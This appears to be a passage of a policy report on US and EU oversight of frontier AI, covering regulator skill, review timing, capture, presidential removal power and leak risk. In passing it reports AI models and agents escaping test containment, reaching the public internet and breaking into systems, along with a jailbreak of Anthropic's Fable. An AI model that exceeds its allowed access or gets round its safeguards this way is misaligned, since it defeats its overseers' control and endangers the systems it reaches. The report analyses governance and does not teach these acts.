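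Managers may behave differently when real money is at stake, so a regulator should also collect data from companies before and after it starts approving models. It could ask customers how often a person checks an agent's work, insurers what they charge, and developers how much they spend on tests that the law does not require. Comparing approved models with older ones would be misleading, because people would use newer and better models more anyway. The regulator could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which business customers receive a notice of approval and which receive the full findings.

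If the tests caught 80% of dangerous models and approval increased exposure by 20%, expected harm would still fall by 76%. If the tests caught only 30% and approval increased exposure by 50%, expected harm would rise by 5%, and the regulator should stop issuing approvals until it had better tests.

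## Can a government body keep the skill, speed and independence it needs?

A regulator with good tests still needs people who can run them and enough staff to finish in time. Its leaders also have to act on the results when a company or a president would prefer they didn't. Bodies in Washington, London and Brussels provide some evidence on all three needs, although the oldest dates only from 2023.

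### Skill

The American figures in this table are for 2026. The British figures, and the European staff number, date from 2025.

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | $10 million a year | Up to about $200,000 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
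| EU AI Office | More than 125, only some of them on frontier models | About €46 million to set it up | Roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month for contract staff, before allowances |

CAISI's budget is its tightest limit. If an examiner costs $300,000 a year including benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing.

The British institute has shown that a government can recruit good people without matching the industry's pay. Its top research salary of £145,000 (about $190,000) is slightly below the American ceiling, and more than half of it is a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. Yet it hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Early access to unreleased models and the chance to do public service probably help. Anthropic lists the institute among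 the organisations that together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch. A developer would have little reason to give incompetent testers that access. However, the institute has never had to decide whether a company may release a model.

The AI Office uses outside experts to compensate for its small staff. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises it, and in 2025 the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million to help assess the dangers of general-purpose models. This brings in specialists quickly, but the Office still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work.

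*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) relays a report that the US National Security Agency borrowed half a dozen engineers from Anthropic to work on offensive cyber operations. The agency also runs the classified benchmarks for frontier models. Nothing suggests that these engineers work on the benchmarks, but an agency that depends on a company's staff may find it harder to judge that company's products.

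Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thinks the Trump administration was unprepared to vet models at all. He told Politico there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS. Khan's criticism may be partisan, but CAISI's budget supports it.

A regulator could make companies run most of the tests, as the FDA does, but it would still need a few people good enough to notice what a company had left out, and those are the people developers most want to hire.

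### Speed

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team at the regulator takes 30 days to review each one. The 30 reviews would take 900 days of team time a year. If releases are evenly spaced and each team works all 365 days without a gap between reviews, the regulator needs about 2.5 teams. If teams need a week between reviews to write up their findings, it needs about three.

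Releases are unlikely to be evenly spaced. If they came at random and every review started immediately, more than three reviews would be in progress on about 24% of days, and more than five on about 4%. The regulator would therefore need five teams, twice the average number of reviews in progress, to avoid most delays. Real releases may bunch even more, because developers like to answer a rival's launch with one of their own. If all five developers submitted a model on the same day to a regulator with three teams, two would wait 30 days for a review to start and get an answer 60 days after submitting. Being last could cost a company a lot of sales, so developers would lobby over the order of the queue.

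Five teams would also be expensive. If each team had five examiners for each of four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), the regulator would need 100 examiners. At $300,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget, excluding computing costs. Also reviewing six internal models a year from each developer would roughly double the work.

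Legislators also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes before the tests are finished. Under Beier and MacCarthy's proposal the model would count as approved, so a developer with something to hide would gain by answering questions slowly. If a missed deadline counted as refusal, the agency's delays would hold up the developer, and officials would have less reason to hurry. Drug approval works roughly this way. The FDA has target dates for its reviews, but missing one does not allow the company to start selling the drug.

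American merger law, the source of Beier and MacCarthy's deadline, contains a compromise. If officials ask for more information during the usual 30-day waiting period, the companies generally have to wait until 30 days after they have supplied it. An AI law could likewise pause the deadline while a developer withheld records or access to a model, but not merely because the agency was short of staff. Officials could also let a developer release a model to a small group of customers while tests continued.

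The June executive order does not let officials hold a model beyond 30 days to finish their work. In practice, the government has found other ways to do so.

Earlier access would relieve some of the pressure. If examiners followed a model through training, as bank supervisors follow a bank, they could test unfinished versions and spend the last 30 days on what had changed.

### The AI Office's first enforcement cases

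The EU's experience shows that enforcement can take a long time even when the law already exists. Soares (2026) noted that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Its first cases concern the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude during tests.

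The EU AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can use its formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes those powers as a sequence that starts with demands for documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says recalls are for serious cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies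 monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Office had asked about the two breaches but had not announced a fine or an order over them.

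A developer that releases six models a year would have released two more in that time. Some of the delay comes from the AI Act itself, which exempts research, because both breaches happened during testing. Lawyers told Euronews that this puts the incidents outside the Office's jurisdiction. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the breaches might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the companies convinced a court that the exemption applies, the world's strongest frontier regulator would have little power over a model until its developer put it on the market. An American law could avoid the dispute by stating that it covers testing and internal use.

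The slow start could also be sensible, because losing a badly prepared first case might weaken every later one. But Lawfare's analysis argues that the Office's early choices will determine whether developers take the EU's code of practice seriously, and a company that sees no penalty after several months may conclude that it does not have to.

### How companies capture regulators

Even a fast and skilled regulator might serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. He cited the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed more directly with railways.

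The theory relies on a difference in incentives. Suppose a safety rule would cost four developers $250 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The rule would cost $1 billion in total and produce $3.4 billion in benefits. But each developer would gain by spending less than $250 million to block it, while hardly anyone would write a letter for a $10 benefit, so officials would hear far more from the developers.

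Ernesto Dal Bó's review, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gives the term a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests influence what the state does. In the narrow sense, it means that regulated companies manipulate the agency that is supposed to control them. A company can do this by bribing officials, offering them jobs, threatening to make trouble for them, or controlling what they know.

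The greatest threat to a regulator's independence in frontier AI is probably its reliance on developers for information. An examiner who can learn how a model works only from the people who built it will tend to see its risks as they do. The effect of job prospects in industry is less clear. An official who hopes to join a developer may go easy on it, but may also work hard to become an expert, because companies want to hire experts. Dal Bó found limited evidence on how much the revolving door between agencies and industry matters. A strict ban on moving between them could also do harm, since the British institute would have lost two of its leading scientists under one.

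Capture theory allows for regulators that sometimes act against a company's wishes, because companies disagree and a decision that helps one developer can hurt another. In 2026, however, the clearest threat to the independence of American AI oversight came from the government itself.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of the Mythos model it had held back in April, with stronger safeguards for ordinary customers. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received the government's order to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not immediately separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

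The Commerce Department used its power over exports, citing national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, which it said amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said it had received only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

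Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known something it did not share. But outsiders could not even tell which concern had prompted the order. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman lists three explanations that people in the industry were debating. One was the jailbreak, and another was that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version without White House permission. The third was that officials were continuing a dispute that began when Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

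*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners. It called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

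OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and said that limits kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The company's own blueprint for federal law would let officials test models but not block them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying it complied because cooperation seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI had little reason to risk refusing, since a competitor had just lost its two best models.

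The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to AEI. On 8 July, the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly, 12 days after the preview. Both took less time than a 30-day review, so the federal government can act fast. But speed has little value without a published test, because outsiders can't tell what officials examined or why they changed their minds.

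### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October. Conner had argued this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Despite the June order's disclaimer, the restrictions on Anthropic showed what could happen to a developer that did not cooperate.

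Groups on the right also make this complaint. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary approval system, and AEI described an "ad hoc licensing regime".

The order itself could not have created a permit requirement. Just Security argued that the president would need an existing or new law to require permits, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. The government did not test that prediction because it restricted Anthropic under export law instead. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called this "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

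In late July, it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any.

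Conner's Lawfare article lists what outsiders cannot find out, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point could matter a great deal to the British institute, which depends on American companies giving it access voluntarily. The threshold for a "covered" model is itself classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

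Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a White House able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to a model as a "trusted partner" before an election while the Democratic committee does not. There is no evidence that either has happened. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders could not tell a fair decision from a vindictive one.

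### Presidents can now fire most commissioners

Congress used to protect regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without such a reason, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

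On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed protections against at-will removal (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the president must control the FTC because it "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in NOTUS, *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the president may now remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

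A president could almost certainly dismiss members at will from a commission like the one Sunstein proposed, because making rules, imposing fines and issuing emergency orders look like executive power. Congress could still give the five members fixed terms and reserve seats for both parties. But a president could dismiss the members of the other party, or anyone who refused to approve a favoured company's model, and leave their seats empty.

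The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the court ruled narrowly against the administration in a case about a Fed governor whom Trump had fired for cause, finding that she had not had a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Supporters of an AI commission would struggle to claim the same treatment, since the Fed's protection owes much to its unusual history and its control of the money supply.

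Congress could instead give more of the work to bodies without executive power. A testing institute that only published findings might be able to keep leaders who are protected from firing, though the courts have not settled that. A private body like FINRA is further from the president's control, but the law also limits what it can do. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a private body could not ban a model on its own, and officials whom the president can fire would make the final decision.

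Government AI bodies elsewhere are not independent of politicians either. British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The European Commission both enforces the EU's AI rules and negotiates trade with Washington, so it may hesitate to fine American companies during a tariff dispute.

### Pay, funding, courts and published criteria

Raising pay is the easiest remedy. Congress already lets the banking regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the general federal pay scale. A 2016 law allows the FDA to pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. Paying the 100 examiners in the earlier example an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. Developers could still outbid the government, but Britain's experience suggests that the government only has to narrow the gap.

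A levy on developers could cover the cost without annual votes in Congress. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $32.5 million from that company alone, enough to pay for all 100 examiners at $300,000 each. The law should set the levy by formula, so that no company can threaten to withhold it.

However, fixed funding has not fully protected other agencies, partly because the president can appoint a leader who does not want to spend the money. The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In 2025, the bureau's acting director declined to request more money, and Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw.

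Court review is a better protection against a hostile president because federal judges keep their jobs whoever is in office. It would force officials to give written reasons and evidence, which they had not done for Anthropic when the company issued its statement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims. A new law could restore ordinary review for decisions about AI models. Judges can also act quickly when a statute requires it, and ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court.

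Court review would also restrain good regulators. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a developer could challenge any power that Congress had described vaguely. Some developers might also argue that publishing a model is speech, which the government can rarely block in advance. Congress could reduce both risks by naming the dangers and powers precisely, although a very precise law could miss unforeseen dangers.

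Published criteria would make court review more useful, because a judge could check each decision against them. Anthropic's statement supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials could keep the test questions secret but publish the threshold and the reasons for each decision. For example, they could report that a model broke into a certain kind of network in more than a given share of attempts. If two developers' models got the same result but were treated differently, the developer treated worse could then prove it.

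None of these protections can stop a president from appointing a weak commission that blocks nothing, and courts are better at overturning an agency's orders than at making it act. A law could reduce this danger by setting automatic consequences. For example, a developer could be required to pause internal use of a model that crosses a published threshold until officials give written reasons for lifting the pause.

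### Evidence that would settle these doubts

A contest would be the fairest test of skill. A developer could plant 20 faults in a model and give copies to government examiners, a private verifier and its own safety staff, none of whom would know where the faults were. With 20 faults, only a large gap would be convincing, such as 10 found by officials against 18 by the company. A small gap after several contests would suggest that the government has enough skill, whatever salaries it pays. Regulators should also publish how long examiners stay and where they go next, since an agency could do well one year and lose its best team the next.

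The regulator could test whether 30 days is long enough by continuing a random third of its reviews for another 30 days after release. If examiners often found serious problems in the second month, the regulator would need earlier access or a longer review. It should also publish how many reviews started late, which would show whether it had enough teams.

Independence is harder to measure with so few developers. Evaluators could remove the companies' names from old case files and ask outside experts what they would have decided. If the regulator was consistently stricter than the experts with a president's opponents, or more lenient with companies that had hired its former staff, the pattern would be visible even in a small number of cases. Experts might recognise some of the models, so the files would also have to leave out details that identify them.

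Independent examiners could start with the dispute over Fable. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The examiners could test this claim by giving both models the code from the government's report and comparing the results. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak would not explain why the government shut down Fable and left GPT-5.5 on the market.

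## Does a regulator concentrate secrets and make leaks more likely?

To judge a frontier model, examiners need to see what its developer keeps secret. A regulator overseeing five rival developers would therefore hold secrets that the companies now guard separately, and one break-in could expose them all. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". Its analysis, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, adds that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset.

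But developers lose secrets too, and a regulator could make them improve their security. The total risk of leaks could rise or fall, depending on how well the regulator protects what it collects and how much its rules improve developers' security.

### What a regulator would know

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, while ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act rely more on reports and internal records. A regulator with wide powers could end up holding everything listed in this table.

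| Information | Why a regulator would want it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or access to them | To test a model without its safeguards | Use the model for attacks |
| Results of dangerous tests | To judge whether a model could help make a weapon | Learn which model to use and which methods work |
| Unpatched software flaws that models have found | To make sure someone fixes them | Attack before anyone does |
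| Developers' security plans | To judge whether spies could steal the weights | Find the easiest developer to rob |
| Research progress | To see how fast automated research is moving | Copy the methods, or trade shares on the news |
| The regulator's own test questions and inspection plans | To keep developers from preparing for them | Prepare for them |

The weights are the most valuable item. Sella Nevo, who studies the theft of AI models at the research institute RAND, explained why in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Training Google's Gemini Ultra had cost nearly $200 million, but someone with a model's weights could usually generate 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) for less than half a cent. Stolen weights also stay dangerous after developers release better models, because an older model may be good enough for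 a terrorist. Access to a model on the developer's servers is worth less to a thief, since the developer can cut it off.

A regulator would create some sensitive information that would not otherwise exist. For example, it would probably rank developers by how vulnerable they are to theft, to decide which to inspect first. Nobody outside the companies needs such a ranking now. A spy who obtained it could use it to choose targets.

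### Who might take it or release it

Foreign intelligence services have already broken into the departments that might house an American regulator. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update of widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to steal from. These included the Commerce Department, which would run the FRONTIER Act's system, and the Treasury, whose secretary helped develop the plan for a regulator under the SEC. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had access for about 14 months without being detected.

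Nevo also pointed out that skilled hackers attack the channels through which people report software flaws. Anyone who controls such a channel gets a steady supply of unfixed flaws. If developers had to report the flaws their models found to a regulator, its inbox would become one of these channels, probably among the most valuable in the world.

A regulator's own government might also use the flaws that developers report. According to Nevo, China requires organisations with a presence there to report flaws to the state, which passes them to its hackers. American developers may fear something similar, since the National Security Agency both runs AI benchmarks and breaks into foreign systems. Such use might be lawful and therefore not a leak, but it would give developers the same reason to share as little as possible.

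Insiders are hard to guard against because a regulator has to trust many people. Nevo imagined a developer that gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Even if stricter screening made a regulator 99.9% sure of each of the 100 examiners in the earlier staffing example, the chance that at least one would leak something would be about 10%.

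An examiner who moves to a developer can take secrets without copying a file, for example by remembering which approach worked for a competitor. This risk comes with letting people move freely between government and industry, which helped the British institute recruit its leading scientists.

Secrets can also come out through lawsuits, records requests and Congress. A developer suing to prove that officials treated it worse than a rival will ask for the rival's test results. Judges can seal documents, but lawyers and expert witnesses would still have to read them. American law lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions for trade secrets and classified material, so officials would have to apply those exceptions correctly to every document. Members of Congress can also publish documents. In March 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley released a public letter with a government notice attached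 that was marked "for official use only". The notice described a break-in at a federal cybersecurity agency, including where the agency had kept copies of its encryption keys.

### Regulators that lost secrets

Regulators in other fields already hold information that spies, criminals and the regulated companies want. Five of them had serious leaks or break-ins between 2015 and 2025.

| Body | What got out, or may have | How long it lasted | What followed |
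|---|---|---|---|
| OCC (US banks) | Emails about the condition of banks | Reportedly 21 months | Banks restricted the data they sent |
| CISA (US chemical sites) | Possibly security plans and staff records | Two days | CISA wrote to the sites five months later |
| European Medicines Agency | Documents about COVID-19 vaccines | Two weeks or more | The hackers published altered emails |
| SEC (US financial markets) | Company results before publication | At least five months of trading | Traders made at least $4.1 million |
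| PCAOB (US auditors) | Plans for inspecting KPMG's audits | About two years | KPMG paid $50 million, but fraud convictions collapsed |

Intruders got into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, through an account meant for software, with administrator access to the agency's email. Microsoft noticed the strange activity on 11 February 2025 and warned the agency, which shut the account the next day. On 26 February, the OCC (2025) announced that a "limited number" of email accounts were affected and that it saw no sign of impact on the financial sector.

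In April, the OCC gave a much worse account of the breach. It announced that the emails of its executives and employees had contained "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". SecurityWeek's *Treasury's OCC Says Hackers Had Access to 150,000 Emails* cites a Bloomberg report that the intruders had reached 103 accounts and about 150,000 emails since May 2023. If five AI developers each released six models a year, a regulator would receive reports on about 52 models in a period that long.

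The OCC told bank executives that security firms had found no sign of the intruders moving beyond its email system into its other systems. But the emails themselves contained secrets, because examiners had put them in messages and attachments. An AI regulator could similarly keep model weights in a well-guarded data centre but still expose secrets about what the models can do if its staff discussed them by email.

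The breach also made the OCC's work harder. Several banks learned how serious it was only from press reports in April, and some then restricted what they sent to the agency, according to The Paypers, citing Bloomberg. Banks have to answer their supervisor's questions, but an AI institute that depends on voluntary access could lose most of its information after a similar breach.

The closest parallel to a collection of AI developers' security plans is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which belonged to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Facilities with dangerous chemicals used the tool to report their alarms, fences and weaknesses, so that officials could check whether terrorists could get in. Employers also submitted personal details of 506,191 people for vetting.

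On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in remote-access products made by Ivanti. Four days later, an intruder got into CISA's own system through one of those products. CISA's director later told Grassley that the agency had "rapidly complied" with its own order. The intruder installed a tool for running commands and used it several times over two days, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. CISA had encrypted the data in the system and found no evidence that anyone had taken any.

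According to the notice that Grassley (2025) published, however, CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence", because the system was old and gave a limited view of what had happened in it. CISA had also stored copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although it believed the intruder could not have seen them. The CISA (2024) letter warning chemical sites that someone might have seen their security plans is dated 20 June, almost five months after the break-in. If an AI regulator took that long to tell a developer that spies had its security plans, they might steal the developer's model weights before it could change its defences.

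Hackers can also alter files before leaking them, as happened after a break-in at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in late 2020, while it was assessing COVID-19 vaccines. The hackers put stolen emails on the internet after altering some of them in a way that "could undermine trust in vaccines", the EMA warned. The attack did not delay approval of the vaccines. The EMA's head said it had lasted about two weeks, according to SecurityWeek, but the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later reported that Russian hackers had been inside for more than a month and that Chinese hackers had broken in earlier that year, according to Gizmodo. Somebody who stole an AI regulator's files could likewise forge test results to ruin a rival's launch, and mix them with real documents to make them convincing. To prove which were false, the regulator might have to publish the originals.

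In 2016, a Ukrainian hacker copied unpublished earnings that companies did not have to give the SEC. Companies can send trial filings to the SEC's EDGAR system to check that it will accept them, and some had included real earnings. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, first learned of the intrusion in August 2017. He conceded in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (Clayton, 2019) that "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion."

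Insiders leaked confidential information from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies. In 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits it inspected, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG then recruited people from the PCAOB. One supervisor downloaded confidential files before moving to KPMG, and another employee leaked inspection plans while looking for a job there, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). The SEC alleged that KPMG staff used the plans to go back over the paperwork for at least seven bank audits before inspectors could see it.

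The case also exposed a gap in fraud law. Prosecutors eventually accepted that they had not shown the inspection plans were "property", because the plans had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power", according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. A judge threw out two more defendants' convictions in February 2024, as Jarvis (2024) reported in *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* argues that, under a later Supreme Court decision, confidential government information does count as property. Congress could settle the point for AI by making it a crime to leak a regulator's test questions.

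These cases show that regulators can lose important secrets, but not how often it happens, because regulators that keep their secrets rarely make the news. If these were the only serious leaks among 50 comparable bodies over ten years, each body had about a 1% chance of a serious leak each year. If there were only ten comparable bodies, the chance was about 5%. Undiscovered leaks would raise both figures.

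### Five developers and one regulator

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five developers has one valuable secret and a 10% chance of losing it in any year. The regulator holds copies of all five secrets and has a 5% chance of a breach that exposes them all. The six risks are independent.

Without the regulator, the developers lose an average of 5 × 0.10, or 0.50, secrets a year. With it, the chance that neither the developer nor the regulator loses a given secret is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Each secret then has a 14.5% chance of being lost, and expected losses rise to about 0.73 secrets a year, even though the regulator is half as likely to suffer a breach as any one developer.

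The regulator has a far larger effect on the worst case, in which all five developers lose their secrets in the same year. It raises the chance of this from 0.10^5, or 1 in 100,000, to about 1 in 20.

Now suppose the regulator's security rules cut each developer's risk from 10% to q. Expected losses fall if 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q) is less than 0.10, which requires q to be below about 5.3%. So the rules would have to nearly halve each developer's risk to offset the risk added by the regulator's copies. The chance of losing everything at once would still be about 1 in 20.

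That threshold assumes that losing five secrets is five times as bad as losing one. This is reasonable if the thief is a foreign government that wants every developer's research, but a terrorist who wants help with a weapon may need only one model. The relevant risk is then the chance of losing at least one secret, which rises only from 41% to 44% when the regulator gets its copies. To bring it back to 41%, the rules would only have to cut each developer's risk to about 9.1%. The case against concentration is therefore much stronger for industrial espionage than for terrorism.

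The regulator's yearly risk may be higher than 5%, because hackers would try harder to break into an organisation that holds every developer's secrets. If a developer faces ten serious attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, its yearly risk is about 10%. A regulator that faced 50 attempts a year would have to hold the chance of success to 0.1% per attempt, a tenth of the developer's, to keep its yearly risk at about 5%. If the regulator's risk reached 10%, no improvement by the developers could fully make up for the extra losses.

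However, the 1 in 100,000 figure understates the risk without a regulator, because developers often use the same software and suppliers. One flaw can expose many organisations at once, as happened with SolarWinds. If there is a 1% chance each year that a shared weakness exposes all five developers, the regulator raises the chance of losing everything from about 1% to 6%. This sixfold increase is still large, but much smaller than the 5,000-fold increase estimated without shared weaknesses.

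The calculation also assumes that a breach at the regulator exposes the secrets themselves, such as weights. Suppose instead that the regulator holds only security plans, and that their theft would double each developer's risk from 10% to 20% for a year. The regulator's 5% risk then adds 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.025 expected losses a year, compared with 0.225 when it holds copies of the secrets. Reducing what the regulator holds could therefore lower expected losses more than any likely improvement in its security.

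### Developers and testers already leak

The argument for a regulator is stronger if developers are already easy to steal from. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (August 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that they are. He cited a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. For the most dangerous models, Arnold wanted the government to audit data centres, vet staff and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets, even though he has written at length against excessive government secrecy.

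Reports from 2026 support Arnold's diagnosis. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). One of them worked for a contractor. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond a supplier's systems.

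In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were testing OpenAI's security and did no harm, but a spy might have found the same route. In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop criminals but not skilled government hackers, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

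None of these reports describes the theft of a frontier model's weights, but they suggest that developers could improve their security a lot. Rules could therefore plausibly halve their risk. Without such rules, competition gives developers little reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service.

Private testers concentrate secrets even without a regulator. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 reportedly involved the same testing company, Irregular (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. These incidents were failures to contain models, not losses of secrets, but a firm that serves three leading developers is also an obvious target for spies. Government testers have had containment problems too. OpenAI reported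 that one of the incidents in which its models reached the public internet happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Somebody stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and used about $600,000 of AI credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An API key is a kind of password that lets software use a developer's models. A developer had given METR the credits for free. METR found no evidence that the thief had reached sensitive information.

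The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would raise many of the same concerns as a government regulator, because a verifier with several clients would hold several developers' secrets. If three verifiers divided five developers among them, a breach at one verifier would usually expose one or two companies instead of all five. But there would be three organisations to protect, and the Commerce Department would still receive their reports, with findings about every very large developer.

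The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an oversight body avoids dangerous subjects for fear of leaks, the United States could first learn what a model can do from an adversary. Giving the whole job to intelligence agencies would not fully solve the problem, because classified findings would be little use to a hospital that needed to fix its software. The Council also fears a body that serves those agencies but lacks their protections.

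### Measuring who leaks more

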